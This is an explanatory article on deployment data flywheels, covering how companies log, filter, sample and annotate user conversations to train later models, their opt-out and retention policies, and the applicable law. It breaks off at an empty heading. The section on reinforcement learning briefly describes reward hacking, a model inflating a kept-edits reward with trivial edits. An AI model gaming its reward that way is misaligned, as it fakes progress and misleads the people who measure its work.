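# Deployment data flywheels: training the next model version on user interactions

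## What a deployment data flywheel is and where it came from

A deployment data flywheel is a loop in which a developer uses interactions with a released language model to train the next version. The developer records what people asked, what the model answered and what people did with the answer. The developer then trains the model on part of that record and releases the new version, and users' reactions to it supply data for the next round. The name refers to a heavy wheel that keeps its momentum between pushes. The hope is that a better model will attract more use, which will yield more data and in turn a better model.

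The loop exists because use alone does not change a deployed model. Training sets a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to text. After release, the developer runs many copies at once, all with the same fixed weights. A user may spend an hour correcting a mistake about a tax rule, and the copy that serves the next person will still make it. Only retraining can put the correction into the weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) explain that developers seldom retrain because an update needs training infrastructure, can damage the model's existing skills, and requires new evaluations and safety tests. Their alternative is a memory product that stores written notes from past episodes and places the relevant ones in the model's context, the text it processes before answering. These notes can help any copy that retrieves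 them, but they don't change the weights, so a copy without the notes doesn't have the lesson.

### One conversation through the loop

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a function that crashes when a file is empty. The assistant writes a patch that only hides the error message. The programmer deletes the patch and tells the assistant that the function should return an empty list. The assistant writes a second patch that does this, and the programmer keeps it.

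The product logs the two requests, both patches, the tool calls (the commands the model used to open the file and run the tests), and the deletion. The next step is to check whether the conversation may be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, allows training on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, and excludes business customers unless they opt in. Under rules like these, with default settings, the programmer's conversation would go forward if it came from a personal account but not if it came from an employer's account.

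Software then strips out personal details, such as a password left in the code, and drops broken or duplicate records. Next, the developer turns the remaining records into scores, using both explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a written complaint. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the developer interprets as a judgement, such as the user keeping one patch and deleting the other. That behaviour is easy to interpret in this example, but in other cases a programmer may keep a bad patch because they are in a hurry, or delete a good one because the plan has changed.

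Training then adjusts the weights so that, in similar situations, the model is more likely to produce patches like the second and less likely to produce patches like the first. A single conversation has little effect, so the developer combines a great many. Engineers test the resulting candidate model on a fixed set of problems to see whether it has become worse at anything. They may also run an A/B test, giving the candidate to a random share of users while the rest keep the old version. If the candidate passes, it replaces the old model for everyone. Another programmer with an empty file is now a little more likely to get the right patch at the first attempt, and that programmer's reaction is also logged.

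### What training does to the model

A model's first and largest training stage is pretraining. The model processes an enormous quantity of text and assigns probabilities to what might come next at each point, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. This gives the model broad knowledge of language and the world, but not the habits of a useful assistant. Developers train those habits afterwards, in post-training, and this is the stage where user data mostly enter the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to post-training.

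The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates chosen examples. Each example pairs a context with a response worth copying, such as the programmer's request and the patch that worked. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the text is a much smaller and better selection. Developers can pay people to write the examples or use rejection sampling, in which they have the model generate several responses to one request, score them all, and keep only the best for training.

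Scoring at that scale requires a reward model, because users judge only a small fraction of the responses they see and never judge the ones they do not see. A reward model is a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. A common kind trains on pairs. Given a context $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, it assigns each response a score $r$, and the predicted probability that people prefer $y_c$ is

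$$P = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being preferred, and a response that leads by two points has a probability of about 88%. Training raises this probability for the preferred response in each pair that people have judged. The reward model can then score any number of responses that no person has looked at, though those scores can be wrong.

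Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such scores directly. The model in training, called the policy, produces responses, and each receives a reward based on a reward model, a program that checks the result, or what a user did. Training then makes highly rewarded responses more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely, so nobody has to write the ideal answer. RL works best on on-policy data, meaning responses from the same version that is in training, because scores for an older version's responses may concern mistakes that the current one no longer makes. RL is also prone to reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure does not. For example, if the reward is the share of edits that users keep, a model can raise it by making trivial edits that users don't bother to delete.

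### Flywheels that run without users

Developers also use the word "flywheel" for loops in which a model generates its own training data. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes one for a model that operates computers by clicking and typing. In each cycle, the latest version attempts tasks and produces trajectories, which are step-by-step records of its reasoning, its actions and what appeared on the screen. A validation function marks each trajectory 1 or 0. Those marked 1 join the data for SFT, and the rest go into continual pretraining, a broader stage that tolerates rougher material. After both stages, the model goes through RL on tasks whose outcome can be verified, then generates the next batch of trajectories. The loop also uses data from recruited annotators, some of whom talk through their reasoning aloud while they work at their own computers, but it does not use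 customers' conversations.

A practice loop of this sort can produce as much data as the computing budget allows, and its scores are fairly dependable where a program can check the outcome. But it has no real user, so it provides no direct evidence of what people ask for, how vaguely they ask, or what they will accept. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which discusses a coding model at the software company Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Deployment data contain real requests, but the judgements are noisy. When a company announces a flywheel, readers cannot tell from the word alone whether it trains on its users' conversations.

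### From the self-feeding chatbot to BlenderBot 3

Web search companies were using usage data to improve their products long before chatbots were widely used. Much of the early published work on improving conversational systems this way came from Facebook's AI researchers, including Jason Weston, who is an author of each of the studies that follow.

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the self-feeding chatbot. During a conversation, a classifier estimated from the other person's messages whether that person was satisfied. If so, the person's reply became a new example for the bot to imitate. If not, the bot apologised and asked what it should have said instead, and the answer became a feedback example, which the bot later trained to predict. Replies such as "What are you talking about?" were a far more reliable sign of dissatisfaction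 than a drop in the bot's own confidence.

The deployment was modest, since the people chatting were paid crowdworkers. It yielded 60,000 examples of each type. Hancock and colleagues tested the bot by having it pick the true human reply out of 20 candidates. When they added the new data to 20,000 ordinary training examples, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 39.7%. When they added it to 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%, so the method helped most where there was little other data. Feedback on the current bot's mistakes was slightly more useful than feedback on an older version's, as retraining halfway through collection added 0.4 points. Training the bot to imitate its own replies lowered accuracy from 30.3% to 19.3%, or to 22.7% when the researchers kept only replies that the classifier had rated as satisfying.

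A year later, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) used volunteers instead of paid partners. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, they put their models into a free fantasy role-playing game, where players spoke as one character and a model spoke as another. Over 13,000 people played, and their conversations produced 41,131 training episodes. The researchers trained and deployed models in three rounds, using only crowdsourced conversations in the first and adding players' conversations in the next two. On a test set of players' dialogue, accuracy at the same 20-candidate task rose from 81.6% to 84.6% and then 87.6%. Advertising for players cost about a fifth as much per utterance as crowdsourcing.

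The game also allowed a test on live users, because each episode drew its model at random from a pool. Players were 1.3 percentage points (±0.7) more likely to go on to another episode after talking to a model trained partly on player data, a much smaller effect than the accuracy figures might suggest. A model seven times larger did 3.2 points worse on this measure. It contradicted itself and strayed off topic less, but crowdworkers who tried both models found it repetitive or boring more often. Evidently, making fewer mistakes was not enough to keep people playing. Players also wrote about different things than crowdworkers did, using the word "stab" 8.5 times as often and saying much less about the harvest.

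Both projects could use the human's lines directly as training examples because the human and the model do the same job in small talk or role play. An assistant's users give instructions, which the assistant shouldn't imitate, so the developer has to train on the model's responses instead and needs to know which ones were good. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI paid people to judge responses to real users' requests, while Meta asked the users themselves.

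In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion weights, to adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every message, a short menu of reasons for disliking one, and a box that users could untick to keep a conversation out of the research data. In the first weeks, users reacted to about 7% of the large model's messages. When crowdworkers were shown messages that users had rated on a smaller version of the bot, they agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes.

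Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on what had come in by mid-November 2022: about 228,000 conversations, with some 94,000 thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. By their estimate about 30% of participants had been baiting the bot or sending it toxic messages. To find out how to use such material they tried several recipes on a smaller version of the model, with these results:

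| Deployment data added to training | Replies rated good by the reward model |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| All user messages | 79.0% |
| All bot messages | 84.2% |
| Bot messages with users' own thumbs | 85.1% |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% |
| Bot messages labelled by a reward model trained on thumbs, crowdworkers' ratings and safety data | 90.4% |
| The same, with a second round on the updated model's replies | 94.5% |

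Training on the raw logs barely improved the bot, and training it to imitate the users made it worse. The large gains came once a reward model had separated the good replies from the bad. These percentages need some caution, because the same reward model graded the bots and labelled the training data in the last two rows. Human evaluators also found an improvement, rating 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, against 85.3% for its predecessor. Paid ratings still contributed to that result. About 23,000 crowdworker ratings produced a more accurate reward model than 94,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from users, and combining the two did only slightly better than the crowdworker ratings alone.

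### From months to hours

The BlenderBot 3 report's title describes an agent that "continually learns", but a footnote says that training would happen in successive large batches, with no updating during use. Deployed models still mostly work this way, though the time between batches now varies. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it is usually a few months among model providers. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger went through 15 versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. Cursor can ship a new version of its coding model Composer every five hours. It takes an hour and a half to two hours to release an update to Tab, its model for suggesting a programmer's next edit, and collect the data for the next one.

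## What companies collect and how users give or refuse permission

To train on a conversation, a developer must have recorded it and have the right to use it that way. The records it keeps vary by product, and its right to train on them depends on the type of account, a few settings and the law where the user lives.

### What goes into an interaction log

Companies can log far more than typed messages. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists what the company collects from users of its assistant Gemini: prompts, uploaded files, shared screens, recordings of spoken conversations, the model's responses and thinking steps, feedback, location, and information from connected apps. When Anthropic may train on a conversation, it may use the entire conversation, along with data from the browser tool Claude for Chrome, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. Anthropic excludes raw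 files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless their content is copied into the chat. Meta's training data can include photos that people take with its Ray-Ban glasses as part of a question to the AI, according to Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024).

Users can't always tell what data a product sends. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was uploading entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), in one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much. Some repositories may have contained passwords and access keys. Musk promised to delete everything uploaded until then, though customers had no clear way to check. Axios does not report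 that the company trained on the files, but a setting that only controls training would not have stopped the upload.

### The rules at six companies

The table below compares the rules for individual users. The OpenAI row draws mainly on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the Anthropic row on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and the GitHub row on GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, which covers its coding assistant Copilot. xAI's (2025) answers for users of its chatbot Grok date from May 2025 and are older than most of the other sources. Meta confirms that it trains on people's interactions with its AI features. The Meta entries on opting out and deletion come from Axios' 2024 report, and the entries on retention and human review come from Meta's rules for voice recordings on its Quest headsets.

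| Company | Default | Accounts covered | Retention | Human review | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Saved chats stay in the history; temporary chats last up to 30 days | Staff and contractors may read chats to improve models, unless the user opts out | Removal within 30 days, except for de-identified copies and security or legal needs |
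| Anthropic | User chooses at sign-up or in a pop-up | Claude Free, Pro and Max, including Claude Code | Up to 5 years, de-identified, with training allowed; otherwise 30 days | Safety review of flagged chats; no rule given on who reads them | Removal within 30 days; no use in future training |
| Google | Training while "Keep Activity" is on; audio and live video off | Personal accounts | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Reviewers read a subset of chats | Chats already reviewed stay for up to 3 years |
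| Meta | Training on; no opt-out outside Brazil and Europe in 2024 | Users of Meta's AI features | Up to 1 year for Quest voice recordings | People review Quest voice recordings at an altered pitch | No use in future training |
| xAI | Training unless the user deselects "Improve the model" | Grok app and Grok.com | As long as the user keeps the chat | Authorised staff may read chats to improve models | Removal within 30 days, with exceptions like OpenAI's |
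| GitHub | Training on | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | No period given | No rule given | Users may request deletion |

These settings also differ in whether they cover past chats. Once a user opts out, OpenAI stops training on new conversations, so someone who opts out after two years would also have to delete the old chats to withdraw them. Google and xAI likewise apply the change to future chats, and GitHub stops collecting data from that point on. Anthropic excludes both earlier and later chats from future training.

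### What King and colleagues found in the policies

Companies' rules are hard to compare because they are scattered over many documents. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, examined six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team started with each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, followed the links, and opened an account with each chatbot to find documents shown only at sign-up or in the settings. They sorted the contents of the resulting 28 documents by hand into categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law and partly from the European Union's, and a second team member reviewed each person's work.

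The researchers concluded that all six developers appear to train on users' chats by default, counting a change that Anthropic announced shortly before publication. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. In nearly every case, the main privacy policy left out practices that the company described in a secondary document, and the researchers had to read six documents for OpenAI.

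The study can establish what companies disclose but not what their engineers do, and some of its findings are inferred. Amazon's written policies did not mention training on chats, so the team relied on a notice inside the company's Nova chatbot. The finding about children is based partly on companies that allow teenage users and don't describe treating their data differently, though Google required teenagers to opt in. According to the paper's text, Google's users have no clear way to opt out, but according to its comparison table they do. Google's current notice describes an opt-out. In ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), King said that people outside the companies still don't really know what developers remove from conversations before training on them.

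### Two changes of policy

Anthropic had been the exception among the six. King and colleagues report that its earlier policy allowed training on a user's chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. On 28 August 2025, the company announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that every user of its Free, Pro and Max plans would have to decide whether to allow this training. New users would choose at sign-up and existing users through a pop-up. Anthropic moved the deadline from 28 September to 8 October, after which nobody on these plans could continue without choosing.

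The new terms covered new chats and coding sessions, as well as old ones that a user resumed. Users who allowed training also accepted five-year retention, while those who refused kept the existing 30-day period. Anthropic cited model development and safety work as its reasons for the longer period. A developer that releases a model every few months can use five-year records to train many versions, but will have deleted most 30-day records before the next round of training.

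Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Sydney Wheeler (2025) of Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, instead classed it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy permits training unless the user disables it. King and colleagues agree, although a footnote in their paper reverses the direction. The pop-up made the decision hard to miss, but how free the choice was depends largely on whether the switch was already on when the pop-up appeared. Anthropic did not include that detail in its announcement.

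GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train on data from individual Copilot accounts (the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans) unless their owners opted out. The data include what a programmer types, what Copilot suggests, snippets of code, and the surrounding context. Users who had previously refused to let GitHub collect such data for product improvement remained opted out.

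GitHub says that it does not train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning stored files. But when a programmer works on one of those files with Copilot, the parts sent to the assistant as context count as interaction data, and GitHub may train on them. It may also share the data with affiliated companies, including Microsoft, for their own AI development. A user's opt-out covers both the training and the sharing. GitHub also says it will not give the data to outside model providers for their independent training.

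### Why business data usually stay out

GitHub's change did not apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise, and the other companies that describe their terms for business customers make similar exclusions. OpenAI's exclusion has covered its API, which lets other companies build its models into their software, since 1 March 2023.

The main reason businesses are excluded from training by default is commercial. A law firm or hospital may have promised its own clients confidentiality, and a manufacturer won't want its designs to influence a model that its competitors also use. Such customers have lawyers, negotiate contracts and can take a large account elsewhere. GitHub points to the data protection agreements that govern its enterprise accounts. European law also makes it harder to train on customers' personal data without their agreement, because a supplier that handles such data on a customer's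 instructions generally may not use them for its own purposes. An individual subscriber has little of this bargaining power. King and colleagues call the result a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default and consumers have to ask for it.

A supplier may keep a copy of users' data even if it excludes that data from training. OpenAI normally holds API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Axios reports that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping their users' data for 30 days for safety work, even though several enterprise customers had zero-retention agreements.

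The exclusion also leaves a developer that trains mainly on personal accounts with less data from workplaces, where many of the most demanding uses of language models take place.

### What remains after a user opts out

Explicit feedback is the easiest exception to trigger by accident, because people who have opted out of training may not realise that each rating counts as new permission. If a person switches off training, spends an hour discussing a medical diagnosis with ChatGPT, and then gives one answer a thumbs-down because it contains a wrong date, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years, after separating it from the user's identity, and may use it for training. Google collects the feedback along with the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including uploads and material from connected apps, and keeps what its reviewers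 have examined for up to three years.

Companies also make exceptions for safety. Anthropic may use conversations flagged by its automated systems to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects violations of its rules. When those systems classify a chat as a violation, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven years. OpenAI makes a similar exception for personal accounts in Daybreak, an access programme for sensitive work, where it may train on sessions to strengthen its defences against misuse in cyberattacks. The argument for these exceptions is that, without them, a person trying to misuse a model could change a setting to stop the developer from using their conversations to improve its defences. The drawback is that the developer may also use conversations that a classifier flagged by mistake, even if the user refused permission.

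The main opt-out setting does not cover all data. Changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect OpenAI's separate control for the working environments of its coding agent, Codex. Google's setting does not govern its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving services. Outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in may have no way to opt out. Temporary or incognito chats offer a more complete refusal, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all exclude them from ordinary model training. The companies may still keep these chats for a time, up to 30 days for OpenAI and 72 hours for Google.

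Users cannot remove a conversation from a finished model by changing a setting. Anthropic tells users that if they withdraw permission, their data will remain in models it has already trained and in training runs already in progress. An engineer can find and delete a single record in a log, but in training, each record slightly changes a great many weights, and later records change them again. The finished model therefore has no separate part that holds a particular conversation. To remove a conversation's influence reliably, the developer would have to train the model again without it, which would cost more than any company would spend for one user.

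That influence may also outlast the model. OpenAI used synthetic data from its own models, including GPT-5.4, to train GPT-5.5. Such data can pass on habits that the older model learned from users, even if those users have since deleted their chats. It is unknown how much of any one conversation carries over, but for most conversations the amount is probably negligible.

### What the law requires

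In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for processing personal data. One basis is consent, which requires a clear positive act, so silence or a pre-ticked box does not count. Another is legitimate interest, which lets a company proceed without asking if it has a good enough reason and the effect on people does not outweigh it, though people can object. This gives companies that want training on by default in Europe a strong reason to prefer legitimate interest. Google relies on it to train models on Gemini chats but asks for consent before using audio and live recordings. GitHub relies on it for AI development, and xAI lets European users object to training through their settings. All the companies in King and colleagues' sample that mentioned the GDPR claimed legitimate interest.

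The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how to apply the legitimate interest basis to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. A company must pass a three-step test. First, it must identify a lawful and specific interest, and the Board accepted that developing a conversational assistant can qualify. Second, it must show that it needs the personal data and that no less intrusive method would work. Third, it must weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned, including what they could reasonably expect. Publishing a privacy policy is not enough by itself to create that expectation. Measures such as removing identifiers or offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts can help the company's case.

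The opinion did not approve any particular chatbot, and regulators must still judge each case on its facts. According to the opinion, if a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, later use of the model may be unlawful too. A regulator can order the company to erase the dataset or even the model. Erasing the model would remove what it had already learned from users' data, which an individual opt-out cannot do, but nobody could use the model afterward.

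The United States has no general federal privacy law. California gives residents rights that include seeing and deleting their data, but it does not prohibit companies from collecting it. At the federal level, the main constraint is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned that a company may break the law if it starts using customers' data for AI training and informs them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. By that standard, the changes at Anthropic and GitHub look fairly safe, since both announced them in advance and applied them to use after a set date or after the user's acceptance. The warning offers little guidance on whether an openly announced default is fair. King and colleagues count three cases in which the FTC made companies delete both personal data and the algorithms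 built with it, but none of those companies developed large language models.

European law also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether it trained the model on users' interactions with that model. It answers "Yes" to the next question, about data from its other services, and names ChatGPT and Codex. The first answer is misleading on its own because people mostly use OpenAI's models through such services. The summary confirms that OpenAI trained a specific released model on user data in the form of text, images, video and audio. It does not state how much of this data OpenAI used or at what stage of training.

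### The argument over defaults

Part of the practical case for training by default is that most people never change a setting. If only one user in ten does, the developer can use up to 90% of conversations with training on by default, but at most 10% with it off, even if users hold the same views in both cases. Users who opt in are also likely to include more enthusiasts and technically confident people than the general public, so a model that learns from them may serve everyone else less well. Microsoft makes this argument in its policy, saying that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages, places and cultural references. In a small example of the same problem, players of Facebook's role-playing game wrote about quite different things than paid crowdworkers did.

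However, data collected under an opt-out default have their own biases. They leave out most business use and everyone who opts out, and people tend to move their most sensitive questions into temporary chats when they know they can. The usefulness of the data is also not evidence that people agreed to provide them.

King and colleagues argue that if users keep whatever setting they find, leaving a switch on is poor evidence of consent. They object to OpenAI's label for its switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusal seem selfish. Users also have little basis to judge the risk, since nobody can easily trace how one conversation affects a model, and people tend to reveal more in a dialogue than in a search box. Some of the people affected never had a setting to change. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that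 Facebook's policy now covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user, including messages, so a friend's decision to allow training can expose someone who refused it.

King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asks for somewhat less. It accepts in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that more data generally make these tools more accurate and useful, but holds that people should always be able to refuse. A third option is to make every user choose, with neither answer preselected. That would probably bring in more data than an opt-in setting that few people find, and each permission would reflect an actual decision. Anthropic's pop-up shows that a company can ask all its consumer users within weeks.

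## From raw logs to a training set: filtering, sampling and human review

Even when a developer has permission to train on a conversation, it probably never will, partly because there are too many. Nie and colleagues write that Meta's chat characters produce too much daily traffic to use all of it in post-training. Many conversations are also repetitive. After a thousand requests to make an email more polite, a model learns little from thousands more. Logs also contain many abandoned chats and attempts to provoke the model.

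Reviewers' time is scarcer than computing power. Suppose a company employs 500 full-time reviewers, who each need five minutes to read and rate a conversation. Together they can review 240,000 a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, according to *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026). If each user had one conversation a week, the reviewers would see about one in 3,750. The developer therefore has to choose a small sample for review, and how it chooses determines whose requests shape the next model.

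### InstructGPT's prompts

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an early and well-documented example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified those customers that it might train on what they typed. The team left out prompts from customers' finished products, so the sample better represented people experimenting with a model than the public using apps built on one.

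People rarely gave plain instructions to the older GPT-3, so OpenAI initially had little to select from. Its contractors therefore wrote requests to train the first instruction-following version, basing some on the uses people had described when applying for access. Once that version was on the Playground, users gave it real instructions, which became the prompts for training later versions.

The team removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. A customer who applies the same instructions to 500 product reviews, for example, produces 500 such prompts. They also kept at most 200 prompts per user ID, so that a few very active customers wouldn't dominate the data. They put all of each user's prompts into either the training data or the test data, because otherwise the model could have scored well by learning particular customers' habits, even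 if it served new customers poorly. Finally, they screened the training prompts for personal information.

This left about 13,000 training prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Contractors wrote example answers to the SFT prompts and ranked the model's responses to the reward model prompts. They had also written some of the prompts in those two sets, but all the RL prompts came from customers.

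The customers' prompts were quite unlike the academic datasets of the time. Almost 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only 3.5% asked it to classify something. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0. Evaluators comparing responses to customers' prompts preferred the FLAN version to the model trained on contractors' answers only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version only 26.8% of the time. All three models learned by imitating examples, so much of the gap probably comes from the choice of examples.

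### Three phases at Meta

Meta's pipeline for its chat characters starts from millions of real interactions and has three phases. The first is a privacy and safety filter, in which classifiers screen for unsafe content and a mix of fixed rules and models screens for high-risk identifiers. The identifier screening is intended to keep identifying information from annotators and out of the training set.

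The next phase samples for diversity. A small model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. "Pretend to be my grumpy boss" and "act like my angry manager" would have similar embeddings. The pipeline groups the embeddings into clusters and discards prompts that are too close to others. It keeps a fixed proportion of the data, but Nie and colleagues do not disclose what that proportion is.

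Pruning by similarity gives unusual requests more weight than they had in the traffic. Suppose 1,000 people want the grumpy boss and ten want help rehearsing a speech with a stammer. A random 1% sample would contain about ten grumpy boss requests and most likely no speech requests, whereas pruning by similarity might keep five of each. But some requests are rare because they are nonsense or abuse, and any that the first phase missed also gain weight.

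In the last phase, Meta adjusts the sample to meet quotas. At least 10% must be first turns. A long chat has only one opening but many later turns, so without this minimum the model could learn little about starting a conversation, which is when new users form their first impression. No single character may supply more than 3% of the conversations, which prevents the model from making every character sound like a few popular ones.

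Meta also tracks language and region, what the user was trying to do, the length of the conversation, and the quality and difficulty of the prompt. Difficulty turned out to be awkward to measure. A common method is to pick the prompts whose responses get the lowest average reward. When Nie and colleagues tried it, roleplay and romantic prompts came out over-represented fourfold, because their reward model gave lower scores to longer conversations. They switched to the variance of the scores. For $k$ responses to the same prompt, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ and mean $\bar r$, this is

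$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

A long romantic chat might get four responses that all score 1, while a request for a pirate's birthday poem gets responses that score 0, 4, 1 and 3. The chat has the lower average, but its variance is zero. The poem request has a variance of 2.5, which suggests that the model can write a good poem but doesn't do so reliably, and RL can use the difference between the good and bad responses. Selecting by variance can also miss requests that the model fails every time, because their variance is close to zero too.

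Quotas can't fix every gap, so Meta also searched its traffic for particular failures. The model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model made this worse by scoring English replies higher. After Meta built training data from those failures and collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model, the error rate on a deliberately hard test fell from 75% to 1.5%.

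### What a privacy filter catches

Meta has not published error rates for its privacy checks, but OpenAI has published them for a similar model, Privacy Filter. OpenAI's (2025) overview of its privacy practices describes separating ChatGPT conversations from user accounts and filtering out identifying information before training. It also describes using Privacy Filter to mask personal details in training data. OpenAI released a version of the model to the public in April 2026.

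Privacy Filter reads a text and labels each token (a word or part of a word) as ordinary or as belonging to one of eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web links, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Other software can then replace the labelled parts with placeholders. In OpenAI's example, placeholders replace the names and contact details in a work email, which remains readable. They also replace a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone.

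Two numbers describe such a filter. Recall is the share of personal details that it finds, and precision is the share of what it marks that really is personal. These are some of the results for the public version in the model card from OpenAI (2026):

| Test material | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts in six European languages, with corrected labels | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Passwords and keys in program code, with corrected labels | 75.0% | 96.5% |
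| Synthetic legal questions and medical consultations | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic texts in Hausa | 72.0% | 80.1% |
| Short English examples, with a clue before the detail | 95.1% | 86.3% |
| Short English examples, with no clue | 81.6% | 58.4% |

The filter depends heavily on context. It found 92% of phone numbers that followed a phrase such as "this is my home landline number", but only 32% of those that stood alone. This matters in chats, where a person may well answer a question by typing just the number.

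The legal and medical result looks worse than it is because that dataset labels only the author's own details as personal, so the filter loses precision whenever it masks someone else's name. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the dataset's training examples, both figures rose to about 96%. OpenAI uses a specially trained version internally, which may do better on ChatGPT conversations than these tests suggest, but the model card has no figures for it.

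OpenAI also warns that the filter is more likely to miss uncommon names and names that follow regional customs. Even if the filter caught every item in its eight categories, a conversation could still identify someone, for example by describing the illness of the only midwife on a small island. OpenAI cautions against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity. Human reviewers may see details it misses, and a model may later memorise them.

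A developer also has to choose what to do when a filter finds personal details. Masking them keeps the request but can spoil it, for instance when the user wants help formatting an address. Discarding the whole conversation is safer for privacy, but it removes many of the requests that inherently involve personal details, such as help with CVs, letters to a landlord and medical histories.

### What annotators do

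In Meta's system, paid annotators see a character's name, traits and instructions, the conversation so far, and one or more responses to the latest message. They may rate a response by answering set questions, rank two responses by how engaging they are, or rewrite a poor one according to guidelines. The questions always include whether the model refused a harmless request and whether it used a stock phrase. Some annotators work from logged conversations, while others chat with the character themselves and judge each reply, sometimes mildly challenging the character to see whether it stays in role.

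Meta then filters the ranked pairs by how much the two responses differ in length and emoji count. If the preferred response were usually the longer one, the reward model could learn to reward length instead of quality.

At this stage, the annotator's judgment replaces the user's. An annotator may choose a livelier answer when the user wanted a short, plain one. OpenAI used 40 contractors as annotators for InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour reflects the preferences of these contractors and the researchers, not those of humanity in general.

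Annotators also disagree among themselves. To see how much this matters, Nie and colleagues had three people independently compare each pair of responses in a sample from user traffic. They trained reward models on different selections of the resulting labels, then measured how often each model picked the same response as the annotators. The results for the reward model that scores each response separately were:

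| Labels used for training | Agreement with one randomly chosen annotator | Agreement on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of these labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including contradictory ones | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seemed to yield almost no improvement when the reward model was tested against a single annotator's choices, but it yielded a gain of about four points on pairs where the annotators were unanimous. A developer that tested with single labels could therefore have discarded a useful reward model. For training, one label per pair worked as well as three, at a third of the cost. The results were much the same for a reward model that reads both responses together.

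Nie and colleagues caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement than engagement does, because engagement is a matter of taste. The unanimous test excludes every pair on which the three annotators differed, so it measures how well a reward model predicts shared tastes but not how well it predicts the preferences of people who want something else.

### Who reads the conversations

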